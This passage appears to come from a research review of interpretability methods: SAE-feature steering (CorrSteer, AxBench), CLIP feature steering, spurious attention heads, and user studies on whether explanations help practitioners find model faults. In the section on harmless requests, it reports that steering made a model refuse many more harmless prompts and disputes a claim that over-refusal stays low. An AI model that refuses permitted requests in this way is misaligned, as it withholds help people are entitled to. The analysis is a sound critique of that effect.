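CorrSteer runs a language model on up to 4,000 examples of a task and marks each answer as right (1) or wrong (0). For every feature, it records the highest activation on any token the model generated, ignoring the prompt. It then computes the correlation between these activations, zᵢ, and the marks, y:

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) · Var(y))

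The steering strength is the feature's average activation on the correct answers. For example, if a feature has activations of 4, 6 and 0 on three correct answers and 1 and 0 on two wrong ones, its correlation with success is 0.58 and its strength is 10/3, or about 3.3. CorrSteer adds the feature's direction at this strength for every new token, whatever the input.

The method has three versions. CorrSteer-S uses only the feature with the highest correlation in the whole model, while CorrSteer-A uses the top feature from each layer. CorrSteer-P starts with the same features as CorrSteer-A, steers with each one alone, and keeps only those that raise accuracy on a separate validation set above that of the unsteered model. This last step matters because a feature's correlation with success may only reflect an easy topic, just as a high error rate in SAEfarer may only reflect a hard one.

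The table shows how many of the 31 top features in Llama-3.1-8B passed this test.

| Task | What the model has to do | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refuse harmful requests | 27 (87%) |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions with four options | 24 (77%) |
| BBQ, clear | Avoid stereotypes when the text gives the answer | 17 (55%) |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoid stereotypes when it doesn't | 14 (45%) |
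| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder questions with up to ten options | 5 (16%) |

In total, 87 of the 155 features (56%) passed. Each had the highest correlation among about 32,000 features in its layer, so a feature that a practitioner picks from further down a list would probably do worse.

The test is also lenient, since any improvement counts. A feature that changes four validation answers, each equally likely to get better or worse, will still pass 5 times out of 16. For HarmBench, the validation set seems to have had only about 12 prompts. Unsteered Llama refused 2 of the 280 test prompts, so a single extra refusal in validation may have been enough to pass.

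### Gains and side effects by benchmark

Cho and colleagues measure side effects as the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. A value above 0.5 means steering broke more answers than it fixed. The results for Gemma-2-2B are averages over five runs, or three for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and XSTest checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous and refuses harmful ones.

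| Benchmark | Unsteered | CorrSteer-A | CorrSteer-P | Side effects, A | Side effects, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2% | 55.5% | 54.7% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.4% | 30.9% | 30.6% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.5% | 62.1% | 66.0% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| BBQ, clear | 75.4% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 46.6% | 73.8% | 66.1% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| XSTest | 86.4% | 87.0% | 86.5% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
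| SimpleQA | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| GSM8K | 54.4% | 40.3% | 53.1% | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The paper's headline gains, 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 on HarmBench, come from CorrSteer-A, which skips the intervention test. The test helped most on ambiguous BBQ questions, where CorrSteer-P corrected 1,589 answers on average without making any correct answers wrong. The test also prevented most of the damage on GSM8K. On HarmBench, CorrSteer-P's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 20 points) that its average gain is uncertain.

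On MMLU, fine-tuning the model on the same examples gave nearly the same accuracy as CorrSteer-A, 55.75%. But fine-tuning fixed 1,616 wrong answers and broke 1,108 correct ones, while CorrSteer-A fixed 697 and broke 182. CorrSteer-A therefore has an advantage for anyone who wants to change a model as little as possible. Fine-tuning did clearly better on MMLU-Pro, with 35.3% accuracy.

Much of the gain from steering on multiple-choice questions may come from the format of the answers. Gemma often replies with something other than one of the answer letters. In one run, forcing it to choose a letter raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4% without any steering, and CorrSteer-A reached 56.3%. On MMLU-Pro, steering added 3.6 points when the model could write anything, but only 0.7 when it had to choose a letter.

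Cho and colleagues argue that the gains reflect knowledge. They left out the features whose descriptions mention formatting or code, kept those about subjects such as medicine and mathematics, and preserved 89% of the MMLU gain. However, the resulting accuracy of 55.1% is slightly below that achieved by forcing the model to answer with a letter. The argument also assumes that the descriptions are right. Among the features most correlated with refusal on HarmBench, one is described as "references to food and culinary experiences" and another as being about semicolons. The food feature had a higher correlation (0.75) than a feature described as "negative sentiments or refusals" (0.71).

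### More refusals of harmless requests too

The XSTest score in the table combines harmful and harmless requests, so it can fail to show that a model has only become more cautious. Cho and colleagues also varied the steering strength in a single run and counted refusals of harmless requests separately. The project page for *CorrSteer* (2025) adds a strength of one quarter. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

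| Strength | Harmful requests refused (of 280) | Harmless requests refused (of 169) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 4 | 52.2% |
| 0.25 | 144 | 9 | 52.3% |
| 0.5 | 153 | 16 | 52.3% |
| 1 (default) | 169 | 37 | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 169 | 62 | 51.4% |
| 2 | 21 | 11 | 49.9% |

At the default strength, the model refused 39 more harmful requests and 33 more harmless ones. Going from half strength to full strength added 16 refusals of harmful requests and 21 of harmless ones. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that over-refusal stays low. The paper also calls the default Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting is better on one measure without being worse on another. This is true of the default, but also of the two lower strengths, and many practitioners would prefer one of those.

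Cho and colleagues also tested suppression, which most SemanticLens participants relied on, by subtracting the directions of the features most correlated with wrong answers. Subtracting one feature had almost no effect, but subtracting one feature per layer cut accuracy from 75.4% to 12.2% on the clear BBQ questions and from 14.0% to 0.7% on MMLU-Pro. A feature that accompanies errors is therefore not necessarily worth removing. However, CorrSteer subtracts the same amount from every input, even when the feature is inactive, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of setting an active feature to zero.

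### What the 10–15% figure for CLIP measures

Labarta and colleagues took their figure for steerable CLIP features from Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. Joseph's team replaced a feature's activation with a fixed high value in every image patch. They then recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words:

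S = average over images of Σ_w (p′_w − p_w)²

p_w is the probability of word w before steering, and p′_w is the probability afterwards. If steering moves all the probability to one word that had almost none before, S is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words, S is about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, the team's threshold for calling a feature steerable. In a sample of 12,000 features from one late layer, 1,322 (11%) passed, and about 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single word. Across the deeper layers, typically 10–15% of features passed.

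Features that fail the test can still affect the output. A feature that spreads the probability over 100 words changes CLIP's output greatly but scores only 0.01, so it fails. The test also only amplifies features, at a strength so high that further increases made no difference, so removing a feature that failed could still have an effect. The figure is best read as the share of features that push CLIP towards a few specific words. Individual neurons passed at a similar rate, but there are far fewer of them. In a sample of a quarter of each, neurons could push CLIP towards about 50 words of the vocabulary and features towards about 550.

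In a separate test of removal, Joseph and colleagues zeroed the features that were more active on images with a spurious attribute, such as blond hair when the task was to classify gender. Accuracy on the worst group of CelebA rose from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers. On Waterbirds, it rose from 22.4% to 24.6% in the best layer and didn't change in seven of the twelve layers. Allowing losses of up to four points in other groups raised the best results to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds gains are small next to those from SLIM or CRAYON, although those methods retrained a different kind of network.

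Removing features worked better against misleading text. Zeroing 495 features at once raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one set of photographs with words on them, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

A practitioner choosing a feature from a display will prefer one that is easy to understand. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more understandable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and then predict which new passages would activate it. To measure steering, they had another judge rate the outputs from 0 to 2.

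The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Without ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steers better about 65% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for SAEs with about 50 active features per token and disappeared for those with several hundred. These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the most interpretable feature within one SAE is the best one to steer.

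Choosing features by their effect helped more. Wang and colleagues amplified each feature once and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Keeping only the features that caused large changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen-2.5-3B. An older selection method, which also looks at a feature's effect on the output, scored 0.233 and 0.292 on the same two models. All of these scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

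The paper also reports that the link with interpretability vanishes after selection (τ = −0.069). But this τ compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain, not with its score after selection. An SAE that starts with a very low score can easily have a large percentage gain, so interpretability might still predict which SAE steers best after selection.

### AxBench and a partial rebuttal

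The steering scores come from a benchmark that compares many methods on the same task. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, asked two versions of Gemma-2 to follow ordinary instructions while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, 500 for each of four layers. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

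score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is also zero, so a method gains nothing by repeating "bridge" in every sentence until the text stops making sense. The team chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

Prompting did best at steering, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs also did badly at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Subtracting one average from another, much as persona vectors do, was among the best methods for that task. ReFT-r1, a new method that learns its direction from labelled examples, came reasonably close to prompting and fine-tuning at steering. This suggests that the weakness lies more in how people find and label SAE directions than in steering itself.

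Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up this possibility in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling features using posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if it was active often enough on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They discarded features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. With these changes, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting.

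This supports the view that poor labels hurt SAEs' results in AxBench, and fits the earlier finding that automatic descriptions predict the effect of steering for only about a quarter of features. But the 50 matches were carefully filtered, so they show how well the best features can steer, and a practitioner can't assume that a typical feature will work as well. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with many active features could steer well, which casts some doubt on the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for sparser ones.

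AxBench suggests that its comparison with prompting is a little unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That hardly matters to someone who just wants a different output, because prompting works and takes fewer resources. The benchmark is less informative about debugging, because it scores methods on adding a concept to a text, while a practitioner usually wants to remove the cause of an error without changing anything else.

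### An attention head that looks at the text on X-rays

Hospitals often print codes or labels in the corners of chest X-rays, and a classifier can learn to use them instead of the lungs. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched the 144 attention heads of a vision transformer for one that might do this. On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, one head put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch there, while no other head put more than 12.4% on one patch. That head favoured the corner over the lungs in 123 of 200 X-rays.

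The researchers then painted over the corner with realistic tissue. The head's attention to the lungs increased by a factor of 1.52 on average in the 123 affected images and hardly changed in the other 77. This is good evidence that something in the corner, most likely the text, draws the head's attention.

Next, they removed the head from a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into five diagnostic classes. The prediction changed for 6 of the 123 affected images and 4 of the other 77. They report p = 0.340 and conclude that tests of the output cannot detect the head.

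Removing the head had an effect, since ten predictions changed. That p-value tests whether the effect differed between the two groups of images. If it did not, 34% of such studies would still show a difference at least as large as the one observed. The result is therefore compatible with no difference, but also with quite a large one. Based on the counts of changed predictions, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points fewer changes in the affected images to 6 points more. If removal really changed the predictions for 10% of affected images and 5% of the others, a study of this size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

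### Why removing one part may change nothing

Muhumuza and Kalenzi explain the result by redundancy, which means that several parts of a network carry the same information. In an invented example, two heads each send a text signal of 1 to a later layer, which adds the signals but cannot respond to more than 1:

| Heads removed | Signal the later layer uses |
|---|---|
| None | min(1, 1 + 1) = 1 |
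| First | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 |
| Second | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| Both | min(1, 0 + 0) = 0 |

Each head seems irrelevant when removed alone, but together they produce the whole effect. Attribution would also miss them, because the response is flat when both are active. Their effect would show up on an image without text, where both signals are 0 and switching on either head raises the response to 1. A slider that only scales activations can't switch them on, because any multiple of 0 is still 0.

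Testing parts in groups quickly takes a lot of compute, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. But methods that test one part at a time can miss redundant parts. Hufe and colleagues switched a head back on if removing it didn't improve accuracy, so their procedure would leave both heads in the example on. CorrSteer-P also tests each feature alone, so it would discard two features that help only in combination.

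Redundancy is plausible for the X-ray classifier, but the evidence is weak. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed two more heads along with the first, about 20 predictions changed, again with no clear difference between the groups (p = 0.532). They chose these heads for their highly focused attention, but did not show that the heads respond to text. They take the result as proof that the text signal is spread over many other parts of the classifier. A simpler explanation is that it makes little use of the text.

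They could have distinguished between the two explanations using images they already had. They painted out the text and measured the head's attention, but they don't report whether the classifier's predictions changed. If removing the text changed the predictions but removing the head didn't, other parts of the model must carry the information. If neither changed them, the head attends to text that mostly doesn't affect the classifier's predictions.

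### What a debugging tool could show

SemanticLens leaves users to discover a feature's effects themselves. A tool could measure them in advance and show them next to the attribution, along with the global score that P8 suggested, split into errors fixed and new errors. The numbers here are invented, for a photograph of a banana that CLIP calls a zebra and 1,000 other test photographs:

| Feature removed | Attribution to "zebra" | Measured fall in "zebra" | Errors fixed in the test photographs | New errors |
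|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Letter "z" | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both of these | 17 | 15 | 60 | 8 |
| Grass | 6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |

A user who tested the two text features separately would dismiss both, and their redundancy is visible only in the third row. The grass feature looks useful for this photograph but does more harm than good elsewhere, which is the kind of side effect that worried participants. The two counts are more informative than a ratio, because a change that fixes one error and breaks nothing has a perfect ratio but is almost useless.

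The tool should also show the effect of steering with randomly chosen features. When Cho and colleagues replaced CorrSteer's features with random ones, MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%. When the model had to choose a letter, accuracy was 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A large change in the output is therefore weak evidence that a practitioner has found the right feature.

A tool should also compare a person's choice of feature with an automatic one. CorrSteer's complete run with 4,000 examples took about nine minutes on a single consumer graphics card, so a tool could run something similar in the background and test both choices on the same new examples. If the automatic choice does just as well, the display has not improved the correction, though it may still have helped the person understand the fault. That understanding can lead to a better remedy than steering. For example,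 someone who noticed that Gemma was failing exam questions by not answering with a letter could force it to choose a letter and get most of CorrSteer's gain without changing any features.

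## Whether explanations help people find faults they were not told about

Forcing Gemma to answer with a letter is an easy remedy, but someone first has to notice that the letters are missing. Most people in the studies so far had hints about the fault. DeepFuse's participants knew the study was about misleading context, the experts who examined the bird classifier knew it probably relied on backgrounds, and SemanticLens showed the true label next to each wrong answer. A practitioner who takes over a model from a colleague may have none. Two controlled studies from 2020 and 2022 come closer to that situation. They tested older kinds of explanation, mainly heatmaps, which participants could look at but not act on.

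### Rating dog classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's prediction and a heatmap for each photograph. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

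One model was sound, another was trained on randomly assigned labels, and a third had random numbers in place of its last layer. A fourth was trained on images of dogs whose backgrounds identified the breed, such as a canyon behind every beagle. In a fifth condition, a sound model was tested on breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants clearly rejected the model with random labels (median ratings of 1 or 2), usually citing its wrong predictions. They also relied on predictions to reject the model with the random last layer and the one given unfamiliar breeds. Adebayo's team concludes that people rely mainly on predictions, even when they have heatmaps. That was sensible here, since a pug labelled "beagle" is better evidence of a fault than any heatmap. Relying on predictions might not work for X-rays, because most engineers can't tell whether a diagnosis is right.

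The background fault is more informative. The test photographs had the same telltale backgrounds as the training photographs, so the predictions presumably looked fine. The table gives mean ratings for three kinds of heatmap, all based on the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel. Gradient uses this rate directly, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

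| Heatmap | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. With the other two heatmaps, they rated it at least 1.5 points lower, and most participants said that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected. Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that some people still recommended the faulty model, but the ratings suggest that these two heatmaps helped. The study can't show how much, because it compared the heatmaps only with each other, and someone who saw every beagle in front of a canyon might have become suspicious without one.

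### With and without a warning

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later made the missing comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They recruited 200 people, including 30 machine-learning researchers and 21 practitioners. About half had never trained a model. Participants again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the models might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other.

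Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as floppy ears. Someone has to choose the concept in advance and illustrate it with example images. The table shows median ratings.

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
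|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants weren't warned, no group's median rating for the faulty model fell below the midpoint of 3. Only the TCAV group rejected the model when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is effective when people don't know what to look for.

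The table also suggests that some explanations helped a little. People who saw only predictions could not tell the two models apart, while SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating by a point, to 3, a statistically significant difference. That much doubt might lead a careful engineer to run more tests. The influential training images were less useful, because they made people just as wary of the sound model. But the medians don't show whether anyone worked out what was wrong with the faulty model.

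### Heatmaps that highlight an unused tag

The 2022 paper also tested the explanations without human participants. The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class trained with the signal. This happened more than 85% of the time for the faulty models and less than 10% for the sound ones.

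They then compared each model's heatmaps on images with the tag to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match, and two unrelated images score close to 0. These are the results for SmoothGrad:

| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For knees and dogs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. A practitioner who saw a highlighted tag would therefore learn very little about whether the model used it. A practitioner could also easily miss the blurred background, because the similarity was only 0.18 to 0.30 even for models that relied on it.

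To find an unknown signal, someone also has to inspect images that contain it. If 2% of images have a tag, a random sample of 20 has only a 33% chance of including one. Inspecting the model's errors may not help. If the tag appears with the same class in the validation images as in the training images, the model will classify the tagged images correctly, so they won't be among the errors.

Even on images without a tag, heatmaps could contain a clue to the fault. On these images, the SmoothGrad heatmaps of the faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.33 to 0.41. By Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ, although they take the scores as evidence that the heatmaps would not reveal the fault. The difference is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the heatmaps of two sound models are. A practitioner also usually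 has no sound copy of the model for comparison.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations after all. Its evidence is a computed score, which can show that an explanation contains signs of a spurious correlation but not that a person would notice them.

### Data scientists and the age of 38

The dog studies included few practitioners. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who work with machine learning, and used tables of data instead of images. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built similar problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000.

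Eleven people from a large technology company explored the data and the model in a notebook, each using one of two standard tools. SHAP divides each prediction among the input features. InterpretML fits a model that adds up one curve per feature, so its charts show the model's actual calculation. The researchers counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or wanted more tests.

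| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| An age of 38 filled in for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified examples to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

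The last two problems hardly require a chart. For the other four, participants found 11 of 44, or 25%, even though the researchers had asked about the affected features by name. The participants were still confident that they understood the charts (5.6 out of 7 on average).

The model had learned from the filled-in ages that people aged exactly 38 tend to have high incomes. One participant saw this spike on the chart, had no explanation for it and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the data, got a result for age that matched SHAP's and concluded that nothing was wrong. The results matched because the test used the same faulty data. The charts correctly showed that the model relied on this age, but these participants did not ask whether it should.

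Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all participants, 18% gave it a low rating for deployment, 14% were neutral and about two-thirds were in favour. For each type of chart, at most 6% could accurately describe what the scores meant.

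People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. InterpretML users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding, so a better display can help. But everyone in both studies had one of the tools, so we don't know whether people would have been more careful without them.

### What practitioners say they need

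In a more recent survey, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. The paper has authors from Google Research, Microsoft Research and several universities. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Answer | People (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 24 |
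| Wanted to debug a model | 18 |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 |
| Had trouble explaining the results to end users | 15 |
| Had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow | 13 |
| Did not check that explanations matched the model, or assumed they did | 8 |
| Found explanations moderately or significantly helpful | 26 |

Most survey respondents thought the explanations had helped, but many didn't know how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that the data scientists in the 2020 study were also enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. The survey covers explanations in general, so it provides little evidence about steering or SAE features.

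Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations too often stop at showing information. They think a tool should specify what its users can change, who has permission to change it and how the change reaches the model. These details depend on the user's job. For example, a developer might retrain the model, while a safety expert might only have the authority to set a rule the model must follow. The proposal is reasonable, but the survey didn't test whether it would solve the problems people reported.

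It can also be unclear what change a user wants. In *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes* (2023), Crisan, Shang and Brochu gave 20 data analysts a table and three charts of a classifier's genre predictions for 50 films. The researchers had planted errors, such as classifying *Dr. Strangelove* as a romance. The analysts could move, recolour or resize the marks for individual films in a shared slide presentation, and the researchers simulated the model's response by hand.

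Suppose an analyst drags *Die Hard* from "action" to "holiday". The analyst could be correcting one label or asking for all similar films to be treated differently, or might want the film in both genres, which the data did not allow. Twelve of the 20 participants considered it purely an action film, seven thought it was both and one was unsure. Crisan and colleagues also looked at why people sometimes chose not to interact with a chart. The study involved no working model, so it is useful for designing controls but can't show whether the requested changes would have improved anything.

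### Whether intervention would help

Supporters of interactive tools can fairly object that participants in the dog studies could not test their suspicions. One of Kaur's participants wanted a back-and-forth with the tool, asking "can the tool follow up?" Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built *Gamut*, an interactive display for exploring explanations, and found that professional data scientists wanted to use it in their work. But exploring an explanation is different from changing the model and measuring what happens.

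People who already suspect a fault could probably check it better by intervening on the input than by looking at a heatmap. SmoothGrad's heatmaps highlighted the tag about equally for the sound and faulty dog classifiers. But adding the tag to an image and rerunning the model switched the prediction less than 10% of the time for the sound classifiers and more than 85% of the time for the faulty ones.

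Forming the suspicion is harder, because a feature that responds to text would normally be inactive on an X-ray without a tag and so would not stand out in SemanticLens's list. A user who opened only untagged X-rays would be in much the same position as someone looking at heatmaps of those X-rays.

People also have to recognise a fault when they see it. In the census task, changing someone's age from 37 to 38 and rerunning the model would have raised the predicted chance of a high income. The participant who thought the spike made sense might have trusted the model even more after seeing this.

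SAE features may have one advantage over heatmaps, because a list of features can suggest causes the user had not considered. It can also include faults with no clear location, such as the red tint in the skin photographs. But Dreyer's team found the tint themselves, so this doesn't show that a practitioner without their expertise would recognise it as a fault.

Only some of the studies bear directly on whether intervention helps people find hidden faults:

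| Study | People | Could they intervene? | Did they have to find a hidden fault? | Comparison without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | 54 | No | Yes | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | 200 | No | Yes, some with a warning | Yes |
| Kaur and colleagues, notebook task | 11 | They could explore the data and model | Yes, with questions about the affected features | No |
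| EluciDebug | 77 | Yes | No, they improved a classifier's accuracy | Yes |
| SemanticLens | 8 | Yes | No, the wrong answers were visible | No |
| TalkTuner | 19 | Yes | No set task, but some found biases | A plain chatbot, used first |

The first two studies show that people may notice little when they can only look, but not whether sliders would have changed that. The notebook task suggests that freedom to explore may not be enough either, although its participants had no tool for steering the model. The EluciDebug study gives controlled evidence that people can use explanations to improve a classifier, but it changed the explanations and the controls together.

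TalkTuner comes closest to supporting the case for intervention, because users found biased answers without being told which biases to expect, but the four attributes on its panel gave them a good idea of where to look. A practitioner searching for an unknown hospital tag would need a tool that suggested text as a possible cause.

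## The user studies needed to show that practitioners can act

None of the studies so far combined a hidden fault, a way to intervene and a comparison group in a test with people who maintain models. Tests with people are rare in explainable AI generally. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a decade of literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They could confirm a test with people in only 128, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but left out "user study". They point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the figure to only 7%.

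The 128 tests also varied in quality. Thirteen papers didn't say how many people took part, and several others relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

### What counts as acting

Researchers usually rely on intuition to judge whether an explanation is actionable, according to *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024). In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose calling research on a model's workings actionable if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and if those decisions serve a purpose beyond interpretability research.

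They rate such work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action. For example, "suppress feature 30496 on every photograph" is more concrete than "this could inform safety research." Validation is how much evidence shows that the action helps. By these standards, the SemanticLens study scores high on concreteness but low on validation, because its participants corrected only four photographs.

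A study needs a comparison group to test the condition "would not otherwise have made", because nobody can observe what the same engineer would have done without the tool. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones, such as prompting and fine-tuning, and to check that a change leaves unrelated abilities intact.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, studied which actions people have in mind. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, showing them a mock-up of an AI system that recommends drug doses or course placements. From the interviews, they compiled 60 kinds of action and 12 categories of information that people use to take them. Some actions happen inside the system, such as requesting more information, and others happen outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. The largest group is changes in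 what someone believes or intends, with 2,190 coded instances, compared with 200 for actions inside the system and 270 for actions outside it.

These counts describe what people said they would do, because the mock-up did not respond to clicks. The participants were also end users, not practitioners. For debugging, the most useful part is Mansi and colleagues' recommendation to write down in advance which information should lead to which action, and then check whether it does. For example, a developer of SemanticLens might predict that an engineer who sees a text feature at the top of the list will test the model on photographs without text.

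Such a study should also measure changes in practitioners' beliefs, provided that someone checks whether the new beliefs are true. One doctor said that information about the model's variables would mainly make them trust it more, which is an improvement only if that trust is warranted.

### Putting a score on decisions

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that proposals like Orgad and colleagues' leave the task too vague. She says researchers should specify the possible states of the world, how likely each is, what information people see, which actions they can choose, and a score for each combination of action and state.

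In an invented example, an engineer receives 100 models, 40 of which have a fault, and decides whether to repair each one. For simplicity, every repair works.

| Action | Score if the model is faulty | Score if it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 8 | 4 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 10 |

If the engineer thinks a model is faulty with probability p, repairing it scores 8p + 4(1 − p) on average and leaving it alone scores 10(1 − p). Repairing is therefore better when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. The next table compares several strategies. Its last column shows the results if a missed fault scores −20 instead of zero.

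| Strategy | Faulty models repaired (of 40) | Sound models repaired (of 60) | Total score | Total if a missed fault costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every model alone | 0 | 0 | 600 | −200 |
| Repair every model | 40 | 60 | 560 | 560 |
| Engineers without the display | 20 | 12 | 688 | 288 |
| Engineers with the display | 28 | 18 | 716 | 476 |
| Best use of the available evidence | 36 | 12 | 816 | 736 |

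With the original scores, the display helps engineers find eight more faults, which adds 64 points, but they also repair six more models that have no fault, which loses 36. The net gain is 28 points. If each missed fault loses 20 points, the net gain rises to 188, but the engineers would then score higher by ignoring the display and repairing every model.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) name these quantities in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. The baseline is the best score anyone can get without looking at individual cases, here 600 or 560. The benchmark is the best score the evidence allows, here 816 or 736. The behavioural value is the difference the explanation makes to real people, which researchers estimate by randomly choosing who sees it. If the baseline is close to the benchmark, there is little point in running the study, because no display could help much.

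A pilot without explanations is also worthwhile. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond people's own judgements, and the explanations changed accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Participants need to know how their decisions are scored and how common faults are. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that had found shortcomings in people's decisions with AI predictions. Only 10 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision. An engineer who doesn't know that missing a fault loses 20 points will sensibly leave more models alone, and a researcher who deducts those points will mistake this choice for poor judgement.

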